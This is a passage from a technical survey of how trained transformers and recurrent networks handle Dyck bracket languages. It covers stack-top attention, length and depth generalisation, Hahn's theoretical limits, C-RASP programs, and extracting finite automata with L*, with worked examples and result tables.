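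### Training for balance

Wen and colleagues added a penalty to training, called **contrastive regularisation**, which the theory suggests should improve performance on longer strings. They ran the network on each training string twice, once as it was and once with a few nested, fully matched pairs in front. The penalty is the mean squared difference between the two sets of output scores on the original string. It applies to the network's output and doesn't require the attention weights to take any particular form.

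The researchers tested the networks on strings of 400 to 500 symbols, about 16 times the training length. The penalty reduced the average remainder from matched pairs and improved accuracy. Among networks trained without the penalty, those with larger remainders tended to do worse on long strings.

This correlation disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with incomplete bracket strings, but the penalty still helped, so better balance may not fully explain the improvement. The penalty also exposes the network to somewhat longer strings and to familiar brackets in new positions, and either could help by itself. Comparing the penalty with ordinary training on the same lengthened strings would separate these effects.

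### Why other networks attend to the stack top

Later studies found much more regular attention. One of the simplified networks in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* put all of the second layer's attention on the highest-scoring position. It closely matched the original network on every test set except the one with deeper nesting. The sharp attention that Sharma and colleagues found also recurred in most of their training runs.

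| | Wen and colleagues | *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* | Sharma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Dyck-(2,4) in the main tests | Dyck-(20,10) | Dyck-(20,10) and four harder languages |
| Combinations of type and depth | 8 | 200 | 200 to 720 |
| Layers, heads per layer | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Vector size | 50 | 32 | 16 to 64 |
| First layer | trained, or fixed to type and depth | trained | trained |
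| Positional encoding | none, or proportional to position | learned | learned |
| Second-layer attention | varied, mostly not stack-like | nearly all on one position | 0.98 or more on the stack top in 64-number networks |

The number of bracket types is a plausible reason for the difference. A network with uniform attention has to fit the whole stack into one vector, and the construction gives each combination of type and depth its own direction. A vector of 50 numbers can easily hold 8 independent directions, but 200 are too many for a vector of 64. Looking up the stack top requires far less space, because the network retrieves only one bracket's type. Networks can sometimes pack more features into a vector than it has coordinates, so the lack of space makes the uniform solution harder to learn rather than impossible.

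String length may matter too. Standard transformers add the attention output to the token's own vector and then normalise the sum. Wen and colleagues point out that, as finished pairs accumulate, the part of a balanced attention output that identifies the stack shrinks relative to the token's own vector. Sharp attention loses less of its signal on long strings. Wen and colleagues' training strings had fewer than 28 symbols, while those in Sharma and colleagues' main training set averaged 147.

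These explanations remain untested because the studies differ in several ways at once. Ebrahimi and colleagues found stack-like attention with only two bracket types, so it does not require many types, although their test required only one of four heads to point to the right bracket. A useful experiment would increase the number of types from 2 to 20 while keeping the architecture, positional encoding and string length fixed.

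### What interventions can still establish

The theorems show that high accuracy does not imply stack-like attention and that an attention plot alone does not identify the algorithm. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) also notes, about a program recovered from a network trained on Dyck-(1,2), that a bounded-depth solution does not have to be balanced.

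The theorems do not rule out interventions, in which researchers change one part of a network and observe the effect on its output. Wen and colleagues say that researchers can still work out the circuit of a particular model. An intervention tests the one solution that training produced, out of the range of possible solutions that the theorems describe.

However, the balance condition affects how to interpret such tests. Blocking the link to the stack top reduced Sharma and colleagues' networks to guessing, but it would also disable a balanced network with uniform attention, because once all the finished pairs have cancelled, only the stack top carries information about the next closing bracket's type. The result shows that the network needs this link, but not that it attends more to the stack top than to other positions.

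Blocking the link to one half of a finished pair would distinguish lookup from cancellation. In `[]({}`, the stack top is the round bracket. A network that looks up the stack top should predict just as well with the link to `]` blocked. A network that relies on cancellation should often confuse `(` with `[`, which is now uncancelled at the same depth. Blocking the links to both halves of `[]` should restore its correct prediction. Blocking random links had little effect in Sharma and colleagues' networks, which already favours lookup, but that test blocked only one half of a finished pair by chance.

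## What trained transformers do beyond their training depth and length

A trained network is right about its language only over some range of strings, and a machine extracted from it should also reproduce its errors outside that range. The range is limited in both length and nesting depth. The strings `()()()()()` and `((((()))))` are equally long, but the second is five times as deep. The range also matters in practice, as *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* reports readable programs mostly from networks that stay accurate on longer strings than they trained on.

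### Longer strings and deeper strings

Length and depth are easy to confuse because random balanced strings get deeper as they get longer. If all balanced strings with n pairs of brackets are equally likely, their maximum depth averages about √(πn) − 1.5, which is roughly 9 for 64 brackets and 27 for 512. A network that trains on random strings of up to 64 brackets and fails at 512 could therefore be failing because the strings are longer or because they are deeper.

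Failures on longer strings and failures on deeper strings would point to different parts of the network. In the two-step algorithm for finding the stack top, a longer string introduces unfamiliar positions and shrinks the differences between depth-to-length ratios. A deeper string requires the network to produce a vector for a depth that never occurred in training, then use that vector in attention to find the matching bracket.

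Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) separated depth from length in *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages*, a different paper from the one where they derived the depth-to-length ratio. For each language, they trained LSTMs and transformers on next-symbol prediction with 10,000 strings of 2 to 50 symbols. One version of the data had no depth limit, and the other limited depth to 10 in both training and testing. The scores are percentages of strings with every position correct, averaged over the five best settings of each model.

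| Language and network | No limit, 2–50 symbols | No limit, 52–100 | Depth ≤ 10, 2–50 | Depth ≤ 10, 52–100 | Depth ≤ 10, 102–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2, transformer | 95.1 | 21.8 | 99.9 | 92.1 | 36.3 |
| Dyck-2, LSTM | 99.5 | 75.1 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 96.0 |
| Dyck-3, transformer | 87.7 | 26.2 | 90.1 | 48.9 | 6.4 |
| Dyck-3, LSTM | 97.3 | 54.0 | 99.7 | 96.3 | 89.5 |
| Dyck-4, transformer | 92.7 | 36.6 | 94.4 | 49.3 | 5.6 |
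| Dyck-4, LSTM | 97.8 | 50.7 | 99.9 | 95.1 | 87.0 |

On Dyck-2 strings of 52 to 100 symbols, the transformer scored 21.8% without a depth limit and 92.1% with one. The lengths are the same, so the low score without a limit is probably due mostly to depth. But the depth-limited score fell to 36.3% on strings of 102 to 150 symbols, so length also lowers the score. On Dyck-4 the depth limit helped much less, raising the score from 36.6% to 49.3%. The LSTMs still scored well on longer strings when depth was limited.

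Whole-string scores also fall with length when a network's error rate per symbol stays the same, because a single mistake fails the string. If errors are independent, a score of 95.1% on strings of 26 symbols means about one error in 520 symbols. At that rate, the transformer would score about 86% on strings of 76 symbols. Its actual score of 21.8% means about one error in 50 symbols, so its error rate rose about tenfold.

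In another test, Bhattamishra and colleagues kept all strings between 2 and 100 symbols long, trained on depths up to 15, and tested on five progressively deeper sets. Both kinds of network declined gradually, but the transformers did better than the LSTMs. The LSTMs had done better on longer strings, so testing only on longer random strings would have given a misleading comparison.

Transformers can handle deep nesting when their training includes it. Sharma and colleagues' two-layer networks closed distant brackets almost perfectly in languages nested up to 18 deep. Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest that difficulty with longer inputs may come from positional encodings that were absent from training, the same cause they suggest for Shuffle-2.

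### Hahn's limit

A more basic possibility is that no transformer of fixed size can handle these languages at every length. Hahn (2019) proved two results of this kind in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*. Later papers usually cite the work as Hahn (2020), using the year of its journal publication.

Hahn studies transformers with hard attention, in which each head reads only its highest-scoring position, and shows that fixing a suitable fraction of the symbols can draw the attention of every head. The output then depends on at most a constant number of the remaining symbols, however long the string is. For Dyck-1, Hahn first sets the first fifth of the string to opening brackets and the last fifth to closing brackets. The middle still determines whether the whole string is balanced, but the output depends on very little of it, so the network must misclassify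 some strings.

This argument needs no assumptions about the feed-forward part or the size of the weights. It doesn't apply to languages with a depth limit, because a long run of opening brackets exceeds the limit. Yao and colleagues built hard-attention networks that recognise the depth-limited language Dyck-(k,D).

Hahn's result for Dyck-2 concerns ordinary softmax attention, where changing one earlier symbol in a string of length n changes the network's final vector by at most O(1/n). In a string like `([][][]`, an opening bracket is followed by finished pairs, and changing the first bracket from round to square changes which closing bracket is legal. When there are many pairs, the network must give almost the same predictions in both cases.

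Hahn uses cross-entropy, the standard language-modelling loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the symbol that comes next. A network that cannot tell which of two closing brackets is right has an average loss of at least ln 2 (about 0.69) when a closing bracket comes next. In Hahn's model of random strings, these cases stay common at every length, so the average loss stays a fixed amount above the best possible value.

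The result rests on these assumptions:

- The network has a fixed number of layers and heads, and its weights do not change as strings get longer.
- Each part of the network is Lipschitz-continuous, so its output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Layer normalisation can break this assumption, as it does in Yao and colleagues' construction for Dyck-k.
- The measure is loss rather than accuracy. A network that gives the correct closing bracket 50.1% and the other 49.9% is always right about which is likelier, yet has almost the full extra loss.

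Hahn's softmax limit describes what happens as length grows without bound, so it does not predict the length at which a particular network will fail. Its smoothness argument also seems to apply to Dyck-1. Changing the second bracket of `((()` gives `()()`, which lowers the final depth from 2 to 0 and makes the end marker legal. The limit therefore gives no clear reason to expect better results on Dyck-1 than on Dyck-2.

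### C-RASP and its program for Dyck-1

C-RASP distinguishes the two languages. It is a small programming language that Yang and Chiang (2024) designed in *Counting Like Transformers* so that every program translates into a softmax transformer with a causal mask. Each line of a program computes a whole number or a true-or-false value at every position.

A true-or-false line can check the symbol at position i, combine earlier lines with "and" or "not", or compare two numbers. A number line can add or subtract earlier numbers, or count the positions up to i where an earlier line is true. Only counting moves information between positions. The original definition also includes conditionals, minimums and maximums, but the other operations can replace them. The program accepts a string if its last line is true at the last position.

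With the names spelled out, Yang and Chiang's program for Dyck-1 is:

```
opens(i)       = number of positions j ≤ i that hold "("
closes(i)      = number of positions j ≤ i that hold ")"
below(i)       = opens(i) < closes(i)
errors(i)      = number of positions j ≤ i where below(j) is true
never_below(i) = (errors(i) = 0)
balanced(i)    = (opens(i) = closes(i))
accept(i)      = never_below(i) and balanced(i)
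```

On the invalid string `())(`, it gives:

| Position | Bracket | opens | closes | below | errors | balanced | accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | 1 | 0 | no | 0 | no | no |
| 2 | `)` | 1 | 1 | no | 0 | yes | yes |
| 3 | `)` | 1 | 2 | yes | 1 | no | no |
| 4 | `(` | 2 | 2 | no | 1 | yes | no |

The brackets balance at position 4, but the error count still shows that the depth went below zero, so the program rejects.

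Yang and Chiang turn a program into a transformer by using a head with uniform attention for each counting line. As in the averaging construction described earlier, the head stores the count divided by the number of tokens so far, which leaves comparisons between counts unchanged. The `errors` line needs a second attention layer. The construction uses no positional encodings and works at every length, but it assumes unlimited numerical precision.

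No C-RASP program recognises Dyck-2, for the same reason that no real-time counter automaton does. After n symbols, a program with s counting lines can be in at most (n+1)ˢ configurations, too few to track the order of the opening brackets in long strings.

A depth limit makes the problem solvable again. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* includes a proof that Dyck-(k,D) has a C-RASP program whose size is proportional to kD. Such a program can subtract the number of closing brackets from the number of opening brackets separately for each type and depth, so that finished pairs cancel as they do in Wen and colleagues' construction.

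### From programs to predictions

A program for a task shows that some transformer can do the task, but not that training will produce one. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves that, under idealised conditions, transformers generalise from shorter to longer strings on any task with a C-RASP program. If the program never refers to positions, as with Dyck-1, the result holds for networks without positional encodings. For networks with absolute encodings, it holds if the program is written in a version of C-RASP with certain positional functions. Parity has no program even in that version.

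The idealised learner picks the simplest transformer, by a particular measure of complexity, that is correct on all strings up to some length. It does not use gradient descent. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that the guarantee is that transformers trained on longer and longer strings eventually settle on one algorithm. The guarantee does not specify how long the training strings must be.

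The theory therefore predicts that transformers trained on Dyck-1 and the depth-limited languages will generalise to longer strings, and that those trained on unbounded Dyck-2 will not. The prediction for Dyck-2 has weaker support, because the theorem covers languages that have a C-RASP program and does not prove that transformers fail on the others. C-RASP also leaves out selective attention, which Hayakawa and Sato's hand-built network uses to handle Dyck-2 without a depth limit.

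### The October 2026 tests

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* compared the predictions of C-RASP and six other theories with two separate sets of trained networks. Both sets used next-symbol prediction on strings drawn uniformly from all balanced strings of a given size. A string counted as correct only if the network got every position right. In this study, size is the number of bracket pairs, so a string of size 64 has 128 brackets.

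In the first experiment, the researchers trained a new network for each size and tested it on strings of that size. The networks had four layers, four heads, vectors of 256 numbers, and rotary positional encodings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. The training sets ranged from 256 to 65,536 strings, with five runs for each combination. A size counted as solved if at least one run got 90% of new strings right.

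In the second experiment, the researchers trained each network on strings of 16 to 64 brackets and tested it on strings of up to 512. They combined three network sizes with nine ways of encoding position, again with five runs per combination, or 135 networks per language. To pass, a single network had to reach 90% at every string length tested.

| Language | Has a C-RASP program | Largest size solved when training and test sizes match | Any network trained on up to 64 brackets that passes at 512 |
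|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(1,4) | yes | 512 brackets | none |
| Dyck-(2,4) | yes | 512 brackets | none |
| Dyck-1 | yes | 128 brackets | 1 of 135 |
| Dyck-2 | no | 128 brackets | none |

The depth-limited languages were the easiest at the lengths seen in training, but no network generalized to strings of 512 brackets. This contradicts the C-RASP prediction, as did earlier tests by Bhattamishra and colleagues, in which performance on depth-limited languages dropped sharply on longer strings. In contrast, one network passed the length test on Dyck-1, even though none of the networks trained directly on 256 or 512 brackets succeeded.

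C-RASP still matched the length results on 13 of 16 tasks, more than any other theory in the study. It was wrong about the two depth-limited languages and about 1-hop induction, in which the network finds the previous occurrence of the current symbol and outputs the symbol after it. C-RASP has no program for 1-hop induction, but some of the trained networks generalised, so a missing program is not a reliable sign that training will fail.

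The Dyck-2 failure in the first experiment is also weak evidence for the theory. Dyck-1 failed at the same size even though it doesn't need a stack, so the two languages may share some other difficulty.

### Why Dyck-1 fell short

The networks limited to 128 brackets used rotary encodings, which the C-RASP theorem does not cover, and each was trained for only 2,048 steps, so their limit does not refute the theorem. The network that reached 512 brackets had a start token but no positional encodings, which is the set-up closest to the theorem's. Its result also shows that a small transformer can represent a solution for strings of that length. The researchers conclude that unbounded Dyck-1 is hard to learn, and that existing theories do not explain how positional encodings affect which solutions transformers learn.

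A more specific reason may be that the training strings rarely return to depth zero. An opening bracket is always legal in Dyck-1, so the network only has to learn whether the depth is zero. A uniformly random balanced string with n pairs returns to depth zero 3n/(n+2) times on average, which approaches three as n grows, and one of these returns is at the end of the string. A training string of 512 brackets therefore contains about two informative zeros on average.

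A network can do well by ignoring the brackets and assuming that the depth is zero only at the start and the end. This fixed answer is right at about 99.6% of positions and on about 25% of whole strings. The networks that failed on 256 or 512 brackets got between 20% and 33% of whole strings right, close to the fixed answer's score. They may never have learned to count, although the scores alone don't prove this.

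With a depth limit of 4, about one position in twelve is at depth zero, or roughly 43 in a string of 512 brackets, so the limit gives the model far more practice with the zero test. Short strings also help, because a string of 16 brackets returns to zero 2.4 times on average. That may be why training on short strings worked in one case where training directly on long ones did not. Training on long strings chosen to return to zero often, without limiting their depth, could test this explanation.

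The study also tested five pretrained language models, including GPT-5 from August 2025, on strings of up to 256 brackets. With reasoning off, none solved any of the four bracket languages at the largest size, and GPT-5 still had trouble with brackets when reasoning was on. The researchers think the likely cause is the answer format, which required the models to list every legal symbol after every prefix. The results are therefore poor evidence about whether the models can track depth.

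The fixed answer can also make a wrong surrogate look accurate. Suppose a network gives that answer on strings of 512 brackets, and someone proposes a one-counter automaton as its surrogate. Although the network does not count, the two would agree at about 99.6% of positions, but on only about a quarter of whole strings. Testing them on strings where the count returns to zero many times would show the difference much more clearly.

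## Extracting finite automata and where they fail

The simplest surrogate for a trained network is a finite automaton. It can completely describe a network that has learned a depth-limited bracket language, but it can match one that has learned Dyck-1 only up to some depth, and common tests can fail to reveal that limit.

The extraction methods in this section build on L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* constructs an automaton by asking a "teacher" two kinds of question. A **membership query** asks whether the teacher accepts a given string. An **equivalence query** presents a hypothesis automaton and asks for a counterexample, a string on which the hypothesis and the teacher disagree. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) used a trained recurrent network as the teacher, which they believed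 nobody had done before.

### Running L* on Dyck-1

L* records the teacher's answers in a table with a prefix for each row and a suffix for each column. Each entry shows whether the teacher accepts the prefix followed by the suffix. If two prefixes have different rows, they must lead to different states, because the teacher accepts some suffix after one but not the other. If their rows are the same, L* assumes for now that they lead to the same state.

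Suppose the teacher is a perfect recogniser of Dyck-1. L* starts with only the empty suffix. The teacher accepts the empty string but rejects `(` and `)`, so L* adds a second state, and both brackets lead to it. The teacher rejects `((` and accepts `()`, so from the second state an opening bracket leaves the automaton where it is and a closing bracket returns it to the start. This two-state hypothesis wrongly accepts `))`.

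That counterexample gives L* the suffix `)`, which separates the prefixes `(` and `)` that it had treated as equivalent. Adding `)` to `(` makes a balanced string, but no suffix can balance a string that starts with `)`. The new hypothesis therefore has a **reject state**, from which no continuation leads to acceptance. L* also assigns `((` to this state, which makes the hypothesis the automaton for Dyck-(1,1).

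The next counterexample, `(())`, supplies the suffix `))`:

| Prefix | Followed by nothing | Followed by `)` | Followed by `))` | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | reject | reject | depth 0 |
| `(` | reject | accept | reject | depth 1 |
| `((` | reject | reject | accept | depth 2 |
| `)` | reject | reject | reject | reject state |

The prefix `(((` has the same row as `)`, so L* sends it to the reject state, and the hypothesis is the automaton for Dyck-(1,2). The counterexample `((()))` then adds a state for depth 3. If the teacher always returns the shortest counterexample, each one adds a single state and raises the depth limit by one. L* then produces the automata for Dyck-(1,1), Dyck-(1,2), Dyck-(1,3) and so on, and never finishes. These automata grow in a regular pattern that a grammar-learning method can look for.

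### How many states are enough

A short proof shows that no finite automaton could end this process. Call a state live if some continuation leads from it to acceptance. Suppose an automaton with n live states reads n opening brackets followed by n closing brackets. While it reads the opening brackets, it passes through n + 1 states, counting the start.

If any of these states is not live, the automaton wrongly rejects the string. If they are all live, at least two must be the same state, say those after i and after j opening brackets, where i is less than j. Removing the j − i brackets between them then does not change the automaton's final state. The shortened string has too few opening brackets, but the automaton gives it the same answer as the balanced one, so it is wrong about one of them.

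A finite automaton can reject balanced strings or accept unbalanced ones. The automaton for Dyck-(1,2) has three live states and rejects the balanced string `((()))`. Another three-state automaton tracks depths 0 to 2 but stays in the same state when a bracket would take it outside that range. It accepts `((()))`, but also the unbalanced string `(()))`.

An automaton for Dyck-(1,D) needs D + 1 live states. With k bracket types, the number of possible stacks gives the total:

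1 + k + k² + … + k^D = (k^(D+1) − 1)/(k − 1).

No two of these states can be merged, because the closing brackets that complete one stack are wrong for every other. The formula gives 31 states for Dyck-(2,4) and 11 trillion for Dyck-(20,10). L* also makes slower progress, because a shortest counterexample now adds one stack rather than a whole level of depth. Going from depth 3 to depth 4 takes 16 counterexamples with two bracket types, but only one with a single type. At a million membership queries per second, making just one query per state for Dyck-(20,10) would take about four months.

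### Finding counterexamples in a real network

A trained classifier can answer membership queries directly, but nobody has a practical way to answer equivalence queries about it exactly. Weiss and colleagues approximated the answer by dividing the network's hidden state space into regions. Each region serves as one state of a second automaton, and the method explores this automaton and the L* hypothesis in parallel, starting with short strings.

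Suppose two strings lead to the same region but to different states of the hypothesis. The hypothesis then accepts some continuation after only one of them. The method runs the network on both extended strings. If the network disagrees with the hypothesis on either, that string is a counterexample. If it agrees on both, the region is too coarse, and the method splits it. Every counterexample found this way is genuine, but failing to find one does not prove that the hypothesis and the network are equivalent.

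They tried this on two recurrent networks, an LSTM and a similar type called a GRU. Both had learned to recognise balanced round brackets with letters from a to z scattered among them. The training sets held about 44,600 strings nested up to 11 deep, and both networks classified all their training strings correctly. For comparison, they also looked for counterexamples by testing random strings. They limited each extraction to 400 seconds.

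| Network | Source of counterexamples | Depth reached | Agreement with the network on training strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | regions of hidden states | 8 | 99.98% |
| GRU | random strings | 2 | 87.12% |
| LSTM | regions of hidden states | 8 | 99.98% |
| LSTM | random strings | 3 | 94.19% |

As in the worked example, each counterexample raised the hypothesis's depth limit by one. For the GRU, the method then found an unbalanced string that the network accepted, an error that random testing did not find. The resulting automaton captured this error, which perfect training accuracy had hidden, and so no longer described balanced brackets to any depth.

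*Weighted automata* have numbers on their transitions and output a number instead of yes or no. *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (2019) extracted them from a recurrent network trained to output 1 − (1/2)^N for a balanced string of depth N and 0 for an unbalanced one. After the researchers ignored negligible weights, these automata also recognised balanced brackets only up to a certain depth.

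### Why random tests hide the depth limit

Most random strings are unbalanced, so they provide little information about depth. Only about 0.43% of all strings of 50 round brackets are balanced, so an automaton that rejects everything agrees with Dyck-1 on 99.57% of them. Adding 26 letters to the alphabet makes the problem worse. The shortest counterexample to a depth-2 automaton is then `((()))`, one of about 482 million strings of its length. For the LSTM, random sampling took 231.5 seconds to find a counterexample, a longer string nested three deep, while the region method found `((()))` in 3.1 seconds.

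Generating balanced strings on purpose helps, but most of them are fairly shallow. The formula given earlier for their average maximum depth, √(πn) − 1.5, comes to about 7.4 for 50 brackets, where n is 25. To see how often an automaton with a given limit would fail, we can count the strings exactly. Prodinger (2026), in *The height of Dyck paths and checkerboard labellings*, uses a well-known recursion for this. Let H_D(z) be the power series in which the coefficient of zⁿ is the number of balanced strings with n pairs of brackets and depth at most D. Then

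H_D(z) = 1/(1 − z H_(D−1)(z)), with H_0(z) = 1.

The recursion works because a balanced string is a sequence of blocks, each a pair of brackets around a shallower balanced string. For D = 2 the coefficient is 2^(n−1), so four of the five balanced strings with three pairs have depth at most 2, and the fifth is `((()))`.

The next table gives the recursion's results for strings of 50 brackets, assuming all balanced strings are equally likely. The last column is for a test in which half the strings are unbalanced, and the automaton classifies all the unbalanced ones correctly.

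| Depth limit of the automaton | Live states | Balanced strings accepted | Accuracy on the mixed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 2.9% | 51.5% |
| 7 | 8 | 53.7% | 76.8% |
| 10 | 11 | 92.8% | 96.4% |
| 12 | 13 | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| 14 | 15 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

An automaton limited to depth 4 would fail this test badly, but one with 13 live states would pass almost any reasonable threshold, even though balanced strings of this length can reach depth 25. At 100 brackets, the larger automaton accepts only 71.7% of balanced strings. Even smaller automata would pass tests that use shorter strings or a generator that favours shallow ones.

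A tester can avoid the problem by adding one string for each depth n, made of n opening brackets followed by n closing brackets. For strings of up to 50 symbols, this adds only 25 tests.

### Extracting from an imitation of the transformer

A transformer has no running hidden state that could correspond to an automaton's state. In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) dealt with this by training a recurrent network to imitate the transformer, then using L* to extract an automaton from the recurrent network.

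Their transformers were BERT models, which process the whole string at once and classify it using the final vector at a special first position. The researchers alternated between training the recurrent network to give the same answers as the transformer and training it to bring its last hidden state close to the transformer's final vector for the same string. The recurrent network used a frozen copy of the transformer's output layer.

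The next table shows the share of strings on which the transformer agreed with the language, with the recurrent network and with the extracted automaton. Each data set had on the order of a thousand strings, about half of them in the language. Tomita 3 is a standard test language of 0s and 1s in which no odd-length run of 1s comes anywhere before an odd-length run of 0s.

| Language | Transformer and language | Transformer and recurrent network | Transformer and automaton |
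|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(1,2) | 98.24% | 98.99% | 98.99% |
| Dyck-(1,4) | 95.57% | 95.57% | 95.36% |
| Tomita 3 | 92.17% | 89.95% | 97.31% |
| Parity | 50.13% | 49.94% | 99.63% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the automaton for Dyck-(1,4) as "completely correct", although it agrees with the transformer on only 95.36% of strings. The automaton is correct about the language, so it disagrees with the transformer wherever the transformer makes a mistake. If the researchers had skipped the extraction and written down the definition of Dyck-(1,4), their surrogate would have had a fidelity of 95.57%. (If the automaton is exactly right, its fidelity should equal the transformer's accuracy on the same strings. The gap of 0.21 points amounts to about two strings in a thousand and may come from using different samples.)

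The errors may have disappeared before L* began. The recurrent network agreed with the transformer on 95.57% of the Dyck-(1,4) strings, which is what we would see if it had learned the language itself instead of the transformer's version of it. L* checks its counterexamples against the recurrent network, so it cannot find a transformer error that the recurrent network does not reproduce. Matching the hidden states did help, since fidelity on Dyck-(1,4) was only 89.65% without it.

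On Tomita 3, the extracted automaton agreed with the transformer on 97.31% of strings, about five percentage points more than a correct automaton for the language would, so it must have reproduced many of the transformer's errors. It was also harder to read, with around 30 states when fewer than ten are enough to recognize the language.

On parity, the automaton agreed almost perfectly with a transformer that had learned nothing useful, but this probably means little. The automaton came from a recurrent network that agreed with the transformer only half the time, so the automaton and the recurrent network could have agreed on only about half the strings. The transformer may have given nearly every string the same answer, and L* may have stopped at an automaton that did the same, which requires only one state. In that case, the high fidelity would not show that the method works.

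### Querying the transformer directly

Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, objected to the recurrent network that Zhang and colleagues trained to imitate the transformer. L* uses that network's regions, so the automaton's states match regions of the recurrent network and not of the transformer. They also argued that the recurrent network is unnecessary, because a transformer that recognises a regular language must turn each string into a vector that identifies the state the string leads to. The transformer computes this vector from the whole string instead of updating an earlier one, but the vectors can still be divided into regions.

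They therefore applied Weiss and colleagues' method directly to the transformer, using the vectors just before its output layer. They also extended L* to **Moore machines**, which are finite automata whose states can carry any label instead of only "accept" or "reject". A label might be the set of legal next symbols, so the method works for next-symbol prediction as well as classification.

In their first experiments, they trained one-layer transformers with four heads to output the target automaton's state after every symbol. The training set had 10,000 strings of 32 symbols each. They tested on strings of 100 symbols and measured accuracy only on the last ten positions. All figures are averages over three runs.

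| Language | Transformer's accuracy | Average length before its first mistake | Machine's agreement with the transformer | Runs that gave the target machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(1,1) | 99.6% | 88 | 99.6% | 3 of 3 |
| Dyck-(1,2) | 100% | 45 | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| Parity | 45.8% | 17 | 49.6% | 2 of 3 |

Adriaensen and Maene conclude that their method finds the correct machine whenever the transformer has learned the language. The parity result shows that the method can also find the correct machine when the transformer has not learned the language. L* returned the exact parity automaton in two of three runs, although the transformers typically made their first mistake after about 17 symbols and did no better than guessing near the end of the test strings. The search starts with short strings, and the extraction stopped in under a quarter of a second in both runs. Recovering the right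 automaton therefore provides evidence about the network's behaviour on short strings but little about its behaviour on longer ones.

Searching longer would not necessarily give a better surrogate. L* looks for a finite automaton that matches every answer the network gives, so each scattered mistake can require new states. Weiss and colleagues tested an LSTM that had perfect training and test accuracy on simple email addresses, and their method quickly found that the network accepted `25.net`, which is not an address. The hypothesis then grew to 134 states, yet its accuracy on the training strings was close to random. Including a network's errors may therefore turn a small, readable automaton into one that is too large to read and still inaccurate.

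### Networks without a reject state

Adriaensen and Maene repeated their experiment with only valid strings in training, as is usual for next-symbol prediction, and found that the transformers did not learn the reject state. This is because every prefix of a valid string can still be completed, so the training data contains no examples of what should happen after an illegal bracket.

On Dyck-(1,1), accuracy fell from 99.6% to 0%, while the extracted machines agreed with the transformer on 100% of the same positions. These machines had only the target's two ordinary states, so an illegal bracket led back to one of them. The extraction thus showed what the network had failed to learn. On Dyck-(1,2), accuracy was also 0%, but all three extractions reached the 30-second time limit, and the machines agreed with the transformer at only 62.1% of positions.

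A score of zero suggests that nearly all the test strings had broken the rules before their last ten positions. In that case, the 100% for Dyck-(1,2) in the earlier table mainly shows that the transformer could tell when a string was already invalid. The average length before its first mistake, 45 symbols, is a better measure of how well it tracked depth.

Missing reject states can also go unnoticed because of how researchers score next-symbol prediction. **Sequence accuracy** treats the predictor as a recogniser, as described earlier, so a string counts as rejected at its first illegal symbol and the network's later outputs don't affect the score.

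The automaton described earlier stays in the same state when a bracket would take the depth outside 0 to 2. A network that behaves like this automaton and lists the legal symbols of Dyck-(1,2) correctly in each of the three states has perfect sequence accuracy. On `((()))`, for example, it marks the third opening bracket as illegal, so the string counts as rejected. But after that bracket it still lists a closing bracket as legal, even though no continuation could make the string valid.

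Adriaensen and Maene therefore warn that a network can have perfect sequence accuracy when it has learned the wrong language. Sequence accuracy is adequate if the network is used as a recogniser that stops at the first illegal symbol, since that recogniser would be correct. It is misleading when used to infer that the network has all the states of the target automaton.

### Simplified networks on unfamiliar strings

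A finite automaton for Dyck-(20,10) is too large to help anyone understand a network. An alternative is to keep the network and simplify the part under study. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* simplified the query and key vectors of the second attention layer, which determine the positions the layer attends to when finding the matching bracket.

The researchers collected these vectors from 1,000 training strings and simplified them in two ways. One method kept only the few directions along which the vectors varied most, and the other grouped the vectors into clusters and replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster. Older methods for extracting automata from recurrent networks also clustered hidden states, treating each cluster as one state of the automaton. A further simplification put all the attention on the highest-scoring position, which needed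 no data.

They then compared the simplified and original networks on sets of 20,000 strings. The networks had to predict closing brackets that came at least ten positions after their matching opening brackets. A string's bracket pattern is its sequence of opening and closing brackets, ignoring their types.

| Test strings | Original network | Keeping a few directions | All attention on one position |
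|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns seen in training | perfect or nearly so | nearly 100% the same predictions with four directions | close match |
| New patterns, depth up to 10 | nearly perfect | clearly different predictions | close match |
| Deeper nesting | about 75% correct | worse than the original at depths 11 and 12, even with eight directions | slightly better than the original |

Four of the 32 directions therefore seemed to be enough on familiar patterns, but the version that kept only those four did worse than the original network elsewhere, as did the clustered version. The version that put all the attention on one position slightly overstated the original network's performance at deep nesting. Closely matching the original on new patterns therefore did not guarantee a match at greater depths.

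The simplified networks often attended to a bracket whose depth was wrong by two, which suggests they had lost information needed to distinguish nearby depths of the same parity. The strongest directions in the query and key vectors encoded approximate depth and whether the depth was odd or even. Parity helps match brackets because there is always an even number of symbols between a matching pair, but it does not separate depth 4 from depth 6. The original network made similar mistakes, but it also distinguished some depths beyond 10, perhaps using directions that hardly varied on the shallower training strings.

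Fitting the simplification to deeper strings might therefore help. The researchers caution that this might not be enough, because a direction that matters for generalisation can still account for little of the variation between vectors.

A similar gap appeared in four-layer transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified attention heads matched the original less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The largest differences came from one head that helps to copy words from earlier in a function. Among repeated words that the original network predicted correctly, simplifying this head left the prediction unchanged in 75% of cases on Java and in as few as 61% on an unfamiliar language.

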